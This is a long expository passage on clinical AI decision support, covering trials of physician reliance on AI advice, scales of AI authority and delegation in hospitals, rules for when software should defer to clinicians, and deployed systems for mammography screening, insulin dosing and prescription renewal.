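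Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial, looked for signs that physicians had adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, which the paper describes as strong evidence against direct adoption. But the notes would also be similar if physicians made little use of the assessments, and the trial would then provide little evidence about whether physicians can tell good advice from bad.

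Most of these trials tested models that developers have since replaced. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications and found that the median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier. Only half of the trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but clinicians may not be better at catching the ones that remain. Rare mistakes could be harder to catch if a long run of good advice makes clinicians stop checking.

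### Clinicians with AI compared with either alone

Under-reliance gets less attention than automation bias, but it may explain one of the more surprising results on clinical AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so the physicians who had access to it left much of its apparent advantage unused.

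A later trial of patient-care decisions found a clearer benefit. *AI Consilium* reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and that they did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. Written cases arguably overstate the model's ability, because someone has already collected the relevant facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones.

Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes the findings: AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, reports on what appears to be the same analysis that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians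 alone, and that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working alone.

An average like this can't show whether clinicians accepted the right advice, for the reason given in the table. It is probably weak evidence about patients' health too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes.

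The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed more than 100 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed these experiments and argues that the conclusion is too pessimistic, because the experimental designs paid too little attention to human learning. This objection seems important for clinical work. Physicians on a busy ward often don't find out which of the software's recommendations were wrong, and without that feedback they can hardly learn when to distrust it.

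### The Kenyan primary-care trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a trial at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to use either the clinics' usual electronic record or the same record with GPT-4o built in. The software read what the officer entered and returned comments with a green, yellow or red signal, where red meant a critical concern. Officers could ignore this feedback.

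The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the patient's officer had the AI. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

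After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate instead favoured AI, with odds of failure 0.77 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That range is compatible with anything from a sizeable benefit to a slight harm. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. There were 14 hospitalisations or deaths in the AI group and 17 in the control group, too few to compare usefully.

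The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and those of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. These results are the basis for reports that the AI improved diagnosis, but officers could copy the software's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may reflect copied text more than better judgement. Their prescribing changed less. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the control group received antibiotics, although average spending on antibiotics was slightly lower with AI.

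The results on red alerts are the most informative about reliance. The panel reviewed 1,000 of them and considered 91.8% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's choice was clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases. Under-reliance seems to have been a bigger problem than automation bias, since most of the advice was good but officers rarely followed it fully. The two-by-two table has no category for partial acceptance, which was the most common response.

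*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of a nearly identical tool in the same network, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That study was not a randomised trial, and Penda had actively encouraged clinicians to use the tool, whereas the later trial added no incentives to use it. Weak uptake might explain part of the trial's disappointing result. Penda's existing quality checks might also have contributed, because they left less room for improvement. Two of the trial's researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI donated computing credits but had no role in the design or analysis.

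The trial compared the whole tool with no tool, so it cannot show whether the written comments helped officers judge the advice or whether the coloured signal alone would have worked as well.

### Displays that try to improve reliance

If explanations don't reliably help, designers can change when the software gives its advice, or in what form. A common proposal is to have the physician enter a diagnosis before the software shows its own. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also records the physician's unaided opinion, so a reviewer can later see whether the software changed her mind. But it takes time, and a physician who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it. It also doesn't stop physicians from switching from a right answer to a wrong one. The intensive-care physicians had all prescribed before they saw the AI's recommendation,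 and they still changed nearly half of their prescriptions.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. *AI Consilium* reports that both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, and that clinicians working with AI again did not automatically do better than AI alone. The meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the two worked in sequence. We may not be able to learn much about order from that comparison, because studies that used different arrangements probably differed in other ways too. On this evidence, it is hard to recommend designs in which the clinician judges first for accuracy, although they may still be worthwhile for the record they leave.

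Software can also show evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. For a breathless patient, it might list recent surgery and sudden onset as evidence for a clot in the lung, and fever and a productive cough as evidence against it. It would give a similar list for pneumonia. The physician has no single answer to accept, so she has to weigh the findings, and can check each one in the chart. It matters less here whether the list describes how the model reached its answer. But a language model can write a convincing case for a wrong diagnosis, and a balanced layout may make an unlikely diagnosis seem more likely than it is. None of the trials above tested such a display separately, so its effect on reliance is uncertain.

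Displaying uncertainty has more direct support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

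This is encouraging because the cues indicated which recommendations to doubt, which a general warning about AI can't do. The trial does not show which cues mattered. The method also depends on the other models detecting the mistake. They may be better at detecting errors that researchers have inserted than those language models make naturally, especially if all of them learned the same misconception. If three models share a mistake, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than no light. The outcome was again a judgement about written cases.

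The most drastic option is to withhold advice when the software's confidence is low. This removes some wrong recommendations but also some right ones, so a hospital needs to compare clinicians' accuracy with and without the advice at each level of confidence. Suppose clinicians correctly diagnose about 70 of 100 low-confidence cases without advice. If seeing the advice lowers this to 65, the software should withhold it, but if seeing it raises the number to 74, withholding it would mean four fewer correct diagnoses. Knowing that the advice is often wrong isn't enough to justify withholding it, since clinicians may reject the bad suggestions and benefit from the others.

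In the lung pathology trial, pathologists were more accurate with AI at every level of model confidence, including the lowest. Withholding the low-confidence predictions would probably have made them less accurate. This might not hold for less accurate software or less expert readers.

Withholding advice can also mislead clinicians. A nurse who sees no sepsis alert may assume the software rated the patient low-risk, when it could not determine the risk. The screen therefore has to show that the software has withheld its advice. The clinician then has to judge the case without that advice, and it may be just as difficult for them as it was for the software.

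## What decision authority is and how it can be divided

In nearly all the experiments described so far, clinicians could ignore the software, and no treatment followed unless they chose it. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes this as current practice. The clinician keeps all the authority to decide, whether she sees the software's output from the start or only after forming an opinion. Authority is the right to decide what is done, and it differs from influence. A physician who accepts every suggestion still has full authority, even if the software has in effect made her decisions.

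### Levels of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank studied how people could remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms with a computer's help. Engineers still use the report's ten-level scale of how much a computer takes over. The table applies the commonly cited version of the scale to choosing an antibiotic.

| Level | What the software does |
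|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the physician chooses and orders the drug |
| 2 | Lists all the suitable antibiotics |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Orders that one if the physician approves |
| 6 | Orders it unless the physician vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Orders it, then always tells her |
| 8 | Orders it and tells her only if she asks |
| 9 | Orders it and tells her only if its own rules call for that |
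| 10 | Decides everything and takes no account of her |

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the patient gets no drug until the physician agrees, while at level 6 the patient gets it unless the physician objects. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ mainly in what the physician finds out afterwards.

Most clinical software automates some parts of a decision more than others, so a single level of automation can't describe it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) assigns separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Sepsis software automates the first two stages by gathering vital signs and computing a risk, but it may leave staff to choose the treatment and give it. A simple infusion pump automates the last stage, delivering a drug for hours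 on its own after a physician chooses the dose and a nurse types it in.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed choosing each level mainly by its effect on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, with reliability and the consequences of a wrong action as further criteria. If software always calculates children's drug doses, for example, nurses have less to do but may become worse at noticing a misplaced decimal point. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) recommends the same separation for clinical AI. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which also covers robots, adds the question of who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions and remains accountable.

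Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agree with their critic David Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. This is a serious problem for a hospital that wants to use a level to predict how its staff will cope, but it matters less if the hospital only wants to record what the software is allowed to do.

### When authority, ability, responsibility and control don't match

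A system's level of automation doesn't show whether the person who could step in has the authority or skill to do so. In 2012, in work on vehicles that a driver and a machine steer together, Frank Flemisch and colleagues distinguished authority and responsibility from ability (what someone has the skill and means to do) and control (what someone actually influences). They proposed that all four should match for each person and machine. An insulin infusion on a hospital ward is one case where they may not match.

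- Authority exceeds ability if the hospital lets software adjust the infusion but gives it no information about meals. The software may change the dose, but it can't tell that the patient has stopped eating.
- Responsibility exceeds authority if a nurse has to keep the patient safe but only a physician may stop the infusion. The nurse sees that the patient is sweating and confused, which suggests low blood glucose, and has to wait for a call back.
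- Responsibility exceeds control if one physician is in charge of forty patients and learns in the morning what the software gave them overnight. National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes automation as creating more and more jobs of this kind, with very high responsibility and very little to do.
- Control exceeds authority if a technician lowers the glucose target in the software's settings. This raises the dose for every patient on the ward, although nobody gave the technician the right to prescribe.

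Hospitals can usually correct a mismatch from either side, for instance by letting the nurse stop the infusion or by keeping a physician close enough to answer at once.

The American Medical Association released a non-binding framework on 13 October 2026 that uses similar ideas. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it asks healthcare providers to assign accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm. Different people can meet different criteria. In the case of the lowered glucose target, the physician has the authority, the technician has the control, and the software's developer may know most about the risks.

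### From information to autonomous management

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale for clinical software, from A0 to A4. At A0 the software only supplies information, and at A1 it gives advice. A2 is human-confirmed execution, A3 is bounded delegated action, and A4 is adaptive autonomous management. The level depends mainly on whether the software can carry out the action and whether a person has to authorise it for each patient.

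An authority level applies to one task and one action in a particular hospital workflow, so the same product can have several levels. Suppose a tool calculates mealtime insulin for hospital patients with diabetes, and before lunch it calculates that a patient with a glucose of 12 mmol/L needs 6 units. Only the workflow differs between rows of the table; the formula and the answer stay the same. The limits are invented for this example.

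| Level | What happens to the tool's result | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | The screen shows the glucose trend and a forecast, but not the 6 units | Works out a dose and orders it |
| A1 | The screen suggests 6 units | Decides, then writes the order herself |
| A2 | The tool fills in an order for 6 units and holds it | Checks the order and signs it, changes it or deletes it |
| A3 | The tool releases the order itself, because 6 units is below its limit of 8 | Approves the limits beforehand and handles the cases outside them |
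| A4 | The tool gives the 6 units as part of a plan for the whole stay, and revises doses and the timing of tests as the patient responds | Supervises the plan and steps in when necessary |

A study of the tool's accuracy would give the same result for every row, but the chance of catching a mistake would be very different. If a fault turned 6 units into 60, the physician at A1 would have to type the absurd number herself, while at A2 she could miss it when signing a batch of orders. The limit at A3 would block the 60 units every time, but it would allow 8 units for a patient about to skip lunch.

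Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary. Beyond it, the software prepares something that the hospital's systems can execute, and a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for that case before its release. The "AI Resident" in Zhai's *From digital servitude to AI residents* (2026) would mostly belong at A2, because it prepares low-risk packages of routine work for a clinician to review. Zhai would also deliberately slow clinicians down at high-risk points, which seems sensible because a prepared order removes the effort that might have made a physician think about the dose.

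The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 onward, the software acts without anyone approving the particular case at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes the same distinction between drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order. Physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* also distinguished, without prompting, between consulting a tool and handing it part of a workflow. One nurse liked the idea of automatic coordination but wanted to know what the system had done.

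### Permissions and the evidence for them

Liu and Liu want hospitals to write an "automation scope of practice" for such software, stating what it may do and under what conditions. The term comes from the rules about which tasks a nurse or other professional may perform. For the insulin tool at A3, the scope might allow mealtime doses of up to 8 units for adults on two named wards, provided that the glucose reading is less than 30 minutes old and a nurse has confirmed that the meal has arrived. It might exclude pregnant patients and those on dialysis. For kidney care, *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* similarly suggests separate lists of actions that an agent may take automatically, actions that a clinician must confirm and actions that the agent must escalate.

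An "autonomy safety case" would then justify those permissions. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power use a safety case to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here, the safety case has to justify the authority a hospital gives the software, using evidence from the place where it will run, and list the remaining risks. The hospital might first run the insulin tool at A2 for three months. It would count how often physicians changed the proposed dose and how often a patient's glucose fell too low, and test what the tool does when the laboratory connection fails. One remaining risk would be that a patient receives the insulin and then vomits up the meal.

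A low rate of harm in A2 would show only that the tool and the physicians were safe together, because physicians were correcting the tool's mistakes during those three months. To estimate what the tool would have done alone, the hospital would have to examine the doses the tool first proposed.

Liu and Liu also propose withholding, downgrading or suspending actions when the supporting conditions fail. Even a downgrade that seems cautious can create risk. If the insulin tool is downgraded from A3 to A2 at three in the morning because its glucose readings have become unreliable, one physician may suddenly have forty orders to check using those same readings. The safety case should therefore cover the downgrade as well.

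Nobody has yet shown that this scale works. Liu and Liu apply it to documented systems and invented scenarios, and they acknowledge that this doesn't establish its reliability or the safety of delegated action. They call for independent tests of whether people classify the same system the same way, whether hospitals can manage the work, and how using the scale affects care. The first test would need few resources, since researchers could have raters independently classify a few dozen workflows. Liu and Liu also treat greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital's decision to keep its insulin tool at A1 isn't a failure to progress.

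Other scales divide the range differently. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* runs from L0 to L5 and also puts the move from advice to delegated execution at Level 3, but it hasn't been validated either. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has only three levels. At the middle level, a clinician reviews the agent's output before clinical action, and at the top level, the agent runs a whole workflow with minimal oversight. The insulin tool at A3 doesn't fit well into either scale, because it acts alone but only on one small task. A vendor that advertises a "Level 3" product therefore tells the hospital very little unless it names the scale.

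A level also doesn't show how much harm a mistake could do. Software that reorders a missed blood test and software that gives insulin can both be at A3. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* treats autonomy and impact as separate axes and bases the strictness of governance on both. For AI that acts physically on patients, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, argue that authority should also depend on how well people can recover from a credible failure. They ask whether staff can detect, interrupt, reverse or clinically compensate for the failure, and whether its consequences are limited. An error is easier to recover from with an insulin pump and glucose sensor than with a single large injection, because a nurse can stop the pump partway through. Once the patient has received the insulin, the nurse can only treat its effects.

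### Defaults, queues and summaries

Some of the hardest cases to classify are those in which a physician appears to decide everything. Suppose the insulin tool fills in an order for 6 units that takes effect at noon unless the physician cancels it. This is A3, or level 6 on the older scale, because nobody has to authorise the order, though it looks like A2 because she can see the order and stop it. If she is in the operating theatre at noon, the patient still gets the 6 units, and the software stores the same information as if she had looked at the order and agreed with it.

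A default inside a larger form is harder to classify. After surgery, a physician may sign a set of 15 orders in which the software has already ticked a drug to prevent blood clots. No order takes effect without the physician's signature, which suggests A2. But Liu and Liu require authorisation to be informed, and the physician may not have noticed the ticked box. Two careful raters could easily disagree, and their answers might depend on how the screen looks.

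Suppose that software looks for bleeding on brain scans and moves suspicious ones to the top of a radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan and makes every diagnosis, but the software sets the order, which affects how long each patient waits. If each scan takes six minutes to read, a patient who is fifth in the queue would wait 24 minutes. If the software misses the bleeding on her scan and moves four later scans ahead of it, she waits 48 minutes.

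No radiologist approved that delay. The software is probably at A1 for diagnosis, but it is at A3 for ordering the list because it changes the order without anyone's approval. The scale can cover this case only if the hospital counts ordering the list as a task, instead of asking only who makes the diagnosis.

A summary that leaves out a finding is a bigger problem for the scale. Suppose a language model summarizes a patient's record but omits a bleeding stomach ulcer from two years ago, and the physician reads the summary and prescribes a blood thinner. The model prepared no order and recommended nothing, so it is at A0, the lowest level. Yet it may have influenced this decision more than a prepared order would have, because the physician could have questioned an order on the screen but doesn't know about the omission.

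Liu and Liu partly address this by recording "decision influence" alongside the level, as well as how far the system's action extends in time and how far its scope can adapt. The separate levels of Parasuraman and colleagues also help, because they would show that the model does nearly all the gathering and analysis. But a hospital that used only the A-level to decide how carefully to check its software would still check this summary the least.

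### Power to override and required authorisation

People often describe a clinician as being "in the loop" without specifying what she can or must do. She may be able to override the software by rejecting or changing what it does, or the workflow may do nothing until she authorises it. Seck (2026) observes in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* that the power to override lets people correct errors, while requiring their judgement prevents a consequential action from going ahead without it.

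The power to override and the power to authorise differ most when clinicians are busy. Suppose the insulin tool produces 100 orders in an evening and 10 are wrong. The physician has time to check 60 of them before the doses are due, and those 60 include 6 of the wrong ones. She notices half of these. If she has only the power to override, the other 40 orders take effect unchecked and 7 wrong doses reach patients. If the workflow requires her authorisation, only 3 wrong doses reach patients on time, but 40 patients are left waiting for insulin, including 36 whose orders were right. Which arrangement is better depends on whether a wrong dose does more harm than a late one.

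A hospital can use different arrangements for different decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes human oversight as most meaningful before an irreversible or high-consequence action, rather than as a nominal review at the end. The insulin tool might therefore need approval to raise a dose but not to pause an infusion when glucose is falling. The pause would still need a time limit, because some people with diabetes become dangerously ill within hours without insulin.

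Seck's own design sorts cases into four tiers. The software completes the case in two of them, one of which involves spot checks, and suspends it for a person in the other two. Seck tested the design on 11 appeals against decisions about whether an insurer would cover a treatment. Two errors stopped for human review, while each of two simpler designs let five or six wrong decisions through without alerting anyone. (Seck also reports that the system got 10 of the 11 cases right, which is hard to square with two errors.)

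The test is far too small to show how the design performs in practice. A system that suspended every case would also have let no errors through, so a fair comparison would include how many correct decisions were delayed. Choosing which cases to suspend usually requires a numerical rule about confidence or risk. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing governance frameworks don't clearly define how oversight should increase with autonomy, or what level of review is still meaningful.

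### One clinician or a whole team

All these schemes are easiest to apply to one clinician and one machine, but hospital care rarely works that way. *Team-in-the-loop* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of the health service in England and Wales, where each admitted patient has a named responsible consultant, a senior physician who works with junior doctors, nurses and other specialists. Much of the oversight happens when these people question one another, but junior staff sometimes hold back opinions, and even facts, because of the difference in rank. Wilson's (2025) eight dimensions for describing decisions that people and machines make together accordingly include the participants and the control relations between them.

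Research on "human–AI teams" often doesn't make these relations clear. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers in full from hospitals, classrooms, workplaces and elsewhere. In 27 of them, the "team" was one person and an AI. In 23, several people worked as peers around an AI. Terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" were a poor guide to which kind of team a paper studied, because 14 of the 27 single-person papers used them for their outcomes, as did 20 of the 23 group papers.

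Shi and colleagues contrast two clinical studies. In one, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support. In the other, physicians and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive-care teams with an AI agent, and the researchers could observe whether people spoke up and knew who had which information. A review of AI and clinical teamwork could include both studies, but the first provides evidence only about how a clinician uses advice. The same is true of most trials of explanations and automation bias, so they can't show whether a nurse would have stopped a physician from following bad advice.

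Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Of the rest, 45 described a visible AI without specifying who could see it, and 13 did not make clear whether the AI was visible at all. Who can see the output matters for authority. If only the physician sees that the insulin tool suggested 6 units, a nurse who receives an order for 16 has no reason to suspect a typing error. If the nurse sees both numbers, she can ask about the difference, provided she feels able to question a physician and has the right to delay the dose.

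Shi and colleagues chose the papers in their audit to cover varied arrangements, so the counts don't show how common each one is in the field. The coders also found it difficult to decide which arrangement a paper described. One pair agreed on 9 of 16 papers and another on 7 of 15 before the lead researcher settled the disagreements. The split between 27 and 23 therefore depends partly on one person's judgement. The disagreements are a sign that many papers are vague about who was involved.

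## Rules for deciding which cases a machine may handle

A hospital that lets software settle some cases needs a rule for when the software should defer, or pass a case to a person instead. The obvious rule, deferring whenever the software's confidence falls below some level such as 90%, ignores what the person will do with the case. If the physician is no better at judging it than the software, or can't look at it until the evening, deferral adds delay and may not prevent any errors.

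A better rule compares the two options. The software should act when the expected loss from its own decision is less than the expected loss from the clinician's decision plus the cost of the review:

machine's error rate × loss per error < clinician's error rate × loss per error + cost of review

- The loss per error is a number for how bad a wrong decision is. Someone at the hospital has to choose it. If some mistakes are worse than others, each kind gets its own loss, and the hospital adds up probability times loss for all of them.
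- The machine's error rate is the chance that the software is wrong about a case like this one, which may be far from its average over all patients.
- The clinician's error rate is the chance that the person who receives the case gets it wrong, given the time she has and what the screen shows her.
- The cost of review covers her time and any harm to the patient from waiting, in the same units as the loss.

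### A worked example

Suppose software chooses antibiotics for urinary infections. The hospital counts an unsuitable drug as a loss of 100 and a physician's review as a loss of 1, so it would accept up to 100 reviews to prevent one unsuitable prescription. These numbers are invented.

| Patient | Loss if the software acts | Loss if it defers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary infection: software wrong 2% of the time, physician 3% | 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Act |
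| Kidney disease and several recent antibiotics: software wrong 20%, physician 8% | 20 | 8 + 1 = 9 | Defer |
| The same patient, but the physician accepts the software's answer 80% of the time, right or wrong | 20 | 17.6 + 1 = 18.6 | Defer, for almost no gain |

The 17.6% error rate in the last row is a weighted average (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 8%). In 80% of cases the physician repeats the software's answer and is wrong 20% of the time. In the other 20% she judges for herself and is wrong 8% of the time. At this combined error rate, deferral saves 1.4 instead of 11. If she repeated the software's answer in more than about 92% of cases, review would cost more than it saved, and the hospital would do better to let the software decide.

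Automation bias can therefore undo most of the benefit of a good rule. If 80 of every 100 patients have ordinary infections and 20 are like the harder case, the total loss is 560 when software decides every case, 500 when a physician decides every case unaided, and 340 when the rule splits the cases between them. With the 80% acceptance rate, the loss under the same split rises to 532.

The rule can also favor the software when its error rate is uncomfortably high. If the physician on duty would be wrong about the harder patient 25% of the time, deferral has an expected loss of 26, and the software should act even though it is wrong in one case out of five. A confidence threshold would have sent the case to the physician. This patient probably needs a specialist, but the simple rule doesn't consider one unless the hospital includes her as another option.

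### How software learns when to defer

Nobody knows these error rates for a new patient, so developers estimate them from past cases. Research on this grew out of work on abstention, in which a program can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) explains that a fixed penalty leaves out relevant information when an expert takes over. In 2018, Madras and colleagues added the expert's decisions to the calculation, producing the first "learning to defer" method.

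Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) uses a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should settle the case. Whichever settles it receives a penalty that depends on the correct answer. The method trains the classifier and rejector together by treating deferral as one more possible answer. For instance, software that chooses among four antibiotics gets a fifth option, "ask the physician". Training rewards it for picking the right drug and for asking when the physician was right, so it can learn to leave one type of infection to physicians who handle it well.

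*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains the two parts separately, for settings with little data. It also accounts for some errors being worse than others and for limits on how many cases each expert can take. If ten cases qualify for deferral and the physician has time for four, the software should send her the four in which her review prevents the most loss. These may not be the four with the least certain predictions, because some of those may be hard for her too.

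The clinicians' answers are often the expensive part of the data. A hospital that wants to know how each of five radiologists would read 10,000 old scans has to pay for 50,000 readings. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) tries to reduce such costs by limiting the number of expert answers requested during training. According to the paper, earlier methods generally did not address this problem.

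Readings collected for a study can be misleading because radiologists reading old scans have no queue of waiting patients and usually don't see the machine's answer. If, for example, their error rate were 8% in the study but 17.6% on the ward, the software would learn to defer cases that gain almost nothing from their review. Hospitals can check for this by measuring errors in the deferred cases once the system is running.

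The real systems below appear to use simpler methods than these. They divide the work by a risk score, written limits, a staged trial period or a ban on giving advice.

### Mammograms in Sweden

Two radiologists traditionally read each screening mammogram, but breast radiologists are in short supply. In Sweden's MASAI trial, according to Lund University, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, but it never cleared a woman by itself. The rule used the AI's score and didn't estimate how well a particular radiologist would read a particular image.

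ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier analyses found 44% less screen reading and 29% more cancers detected. Those results could not show whether women whose mammograms were read only once were more likely to have a cancer that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last scheduled screening.

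The trial randomised 105,934 women. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. Epocrates reports a specificity of 98.5% in both groups, so the AI group did not have more false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 73.8% in the control group and significantly higher with AI.

ecancer describes the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction. In a trial of this size the two rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was acceptably close to double reading or better, and it passed that test. This is still strong evidence by the standards of clinical AI, because the researchers followed what happened to the women instead of stopping at the radiologists' answers. It applies to the whole package,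 though. The AI's marks may have made up for some of the missing second readings, so a clinic that copied only the sorting couldn't rely on the same result.

### Insulin within a clinician's limits

The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes, on 23 December. The clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the method of adjustment and the glucose target. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, which she can do by voice or text, and the app tells her how much insulin to take next. Nobody approves each dose, so this is delegation (A3 on Liu and Liu's scale). A language model handles the conversation, but fixed logic determines the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* allows the company to make certain updates without a new application only if that logic stays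 deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose.

By default, one adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%. Increases can occur every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and decreases can occur every day. Four 20% increases, made every 3 days, could take a patient from 20 units to just over 41 in less than two weeks. The clinician's maximum dose is therefore an important second limit. Three daily decreases of 20% would roughly halve the dose, and repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

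A cruder form of deferral relies on symptoms. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells her to seek medical attention. It doesn't compare its own likely error with anyone else's, and she has to find someone who can help. This seems sensible for insulin, where a wrong increase can be dangerous within hours, but it may send some people to a clinic with a harmless rash.

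UpDoc's clearance involved no clinical testing. The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, and argued that UpDoc was equivalent to an earlier insulin calculator, d-Nav. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* traces the product to a randomised Stanford trial of voice-based AI for managing basal (long-acting) insulin. The trial is relevant evidence, but it ended in 2022, three years before the clearance. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) dates the public launch to 25 June 2026. IntuitionLabs lists pilot deployments at Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health, based on the company's announcement.

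### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic's software renews prescriptions that a clinician has written, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. It checks the patient's identity and earlier prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and then recommends a renewal or escalates the request to a physician. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived legal requirements that would have prevented the software from renewing prescriptions, and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

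The plan for Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah was to remove the physician in stages. In phase one, a physician would approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. In phase two, the software could send renewals directly, and the company would check 10% of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Random checks would continue in phase three.

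Fierce Healthcare also gives results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. Physicians thought 31% of the software's escalations were overly cautious. Per 100 requests, that is about six renewals that the first physician would not immediately have approved, including two that neither physician approved, and nine unnecessary escalations.

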